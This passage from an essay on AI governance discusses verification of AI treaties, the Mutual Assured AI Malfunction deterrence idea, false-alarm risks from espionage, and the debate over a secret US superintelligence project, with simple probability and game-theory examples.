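Arms control has a mixed record against secret programs. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system, and Western governments learned the scale of the program mainly from defectors. Iraq accepted nuclear inspections, but inspectors normally visited only declared sites, and Iraq pursued a bomb at others until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sought broader powers to visit undeclared sites.

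An AI treaty without surprise inspections would therefore do little against a determined cheat. Surprise inspections would make a hidden site riskier, but both governments would hesitate to let the other's experts into secret facilities. Inspectors might be able to check a chip's records without seeing the model, but engineers would have to build a system for this that both countries trusted.

### Deterrence through espionage

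*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies less on cooperation. It argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals would deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers.

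MAIM could work better than any law against a secret program because spies can investigate without permission, as they did with the Manhattan Project. But a rival cannot deter a program it has not found, and a small team using automated researchers and efficient methods would give spies few people to recruit. Even if spies found the program, that would not make it accountable to the public, since a foreign intelligence service has no reason to disclose what it learns.

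False alarms are a serious danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a hidden program, and that spies report one 80% of the time if it exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If they report one, the chance that it is real is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

If a government attacked in response to every such report, about seven in ten of its attacks would target a program that did not exist. It could wait for more evidence, but that would give a real program more time.

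### The debate over a secret national project

Some people think the United States should run a secured project of its own. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs, so until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". They argue that the government should start preparing early, because a secure data center takes years to build and officials cannot add good security afterwards. They also propose controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use a superintelligent system unchecked.

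They are right that the labs would struggle to resist a determined intelligence service. Their complaint that the government barely knew what the labs were doing is weaker now that the NSA examines unreleased models. Their requirements also conflict to some extent, because limiting the number of people who could leak a project's secrets makes it hard to have many people who could stop its misuse.

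*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before that country builds it. A race would also leave less time to make the system controllable, and the winner's leaders might gain enough power to escape democratic limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise warns that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke a response from China.

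Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. Suppose a country values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, joint racing at 2 and holding back alone at 0. If p is the probability that its rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be more than two-thirds. A country that is 80% sure of its rival will hold back, but one that is 60% sure will race. With these values, a credible rumor of a secret program could be enough to start a race, whether or not the program exists.

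The model is simple, and the argument is weaker if China will race regardless of what the United States does, or if a country would rather race alone than have both hold back. In either case, a more secure American project could be worth its risks. But most of the reasons for such a project justify protecting its methods and weights, not hiding its existence. A government could announce the project, its cost and the people responsible for overseeing it, and still keep the technical work secret. The American nuclear weapons laboratories already operate this way, and Congress votes on their budget every year.
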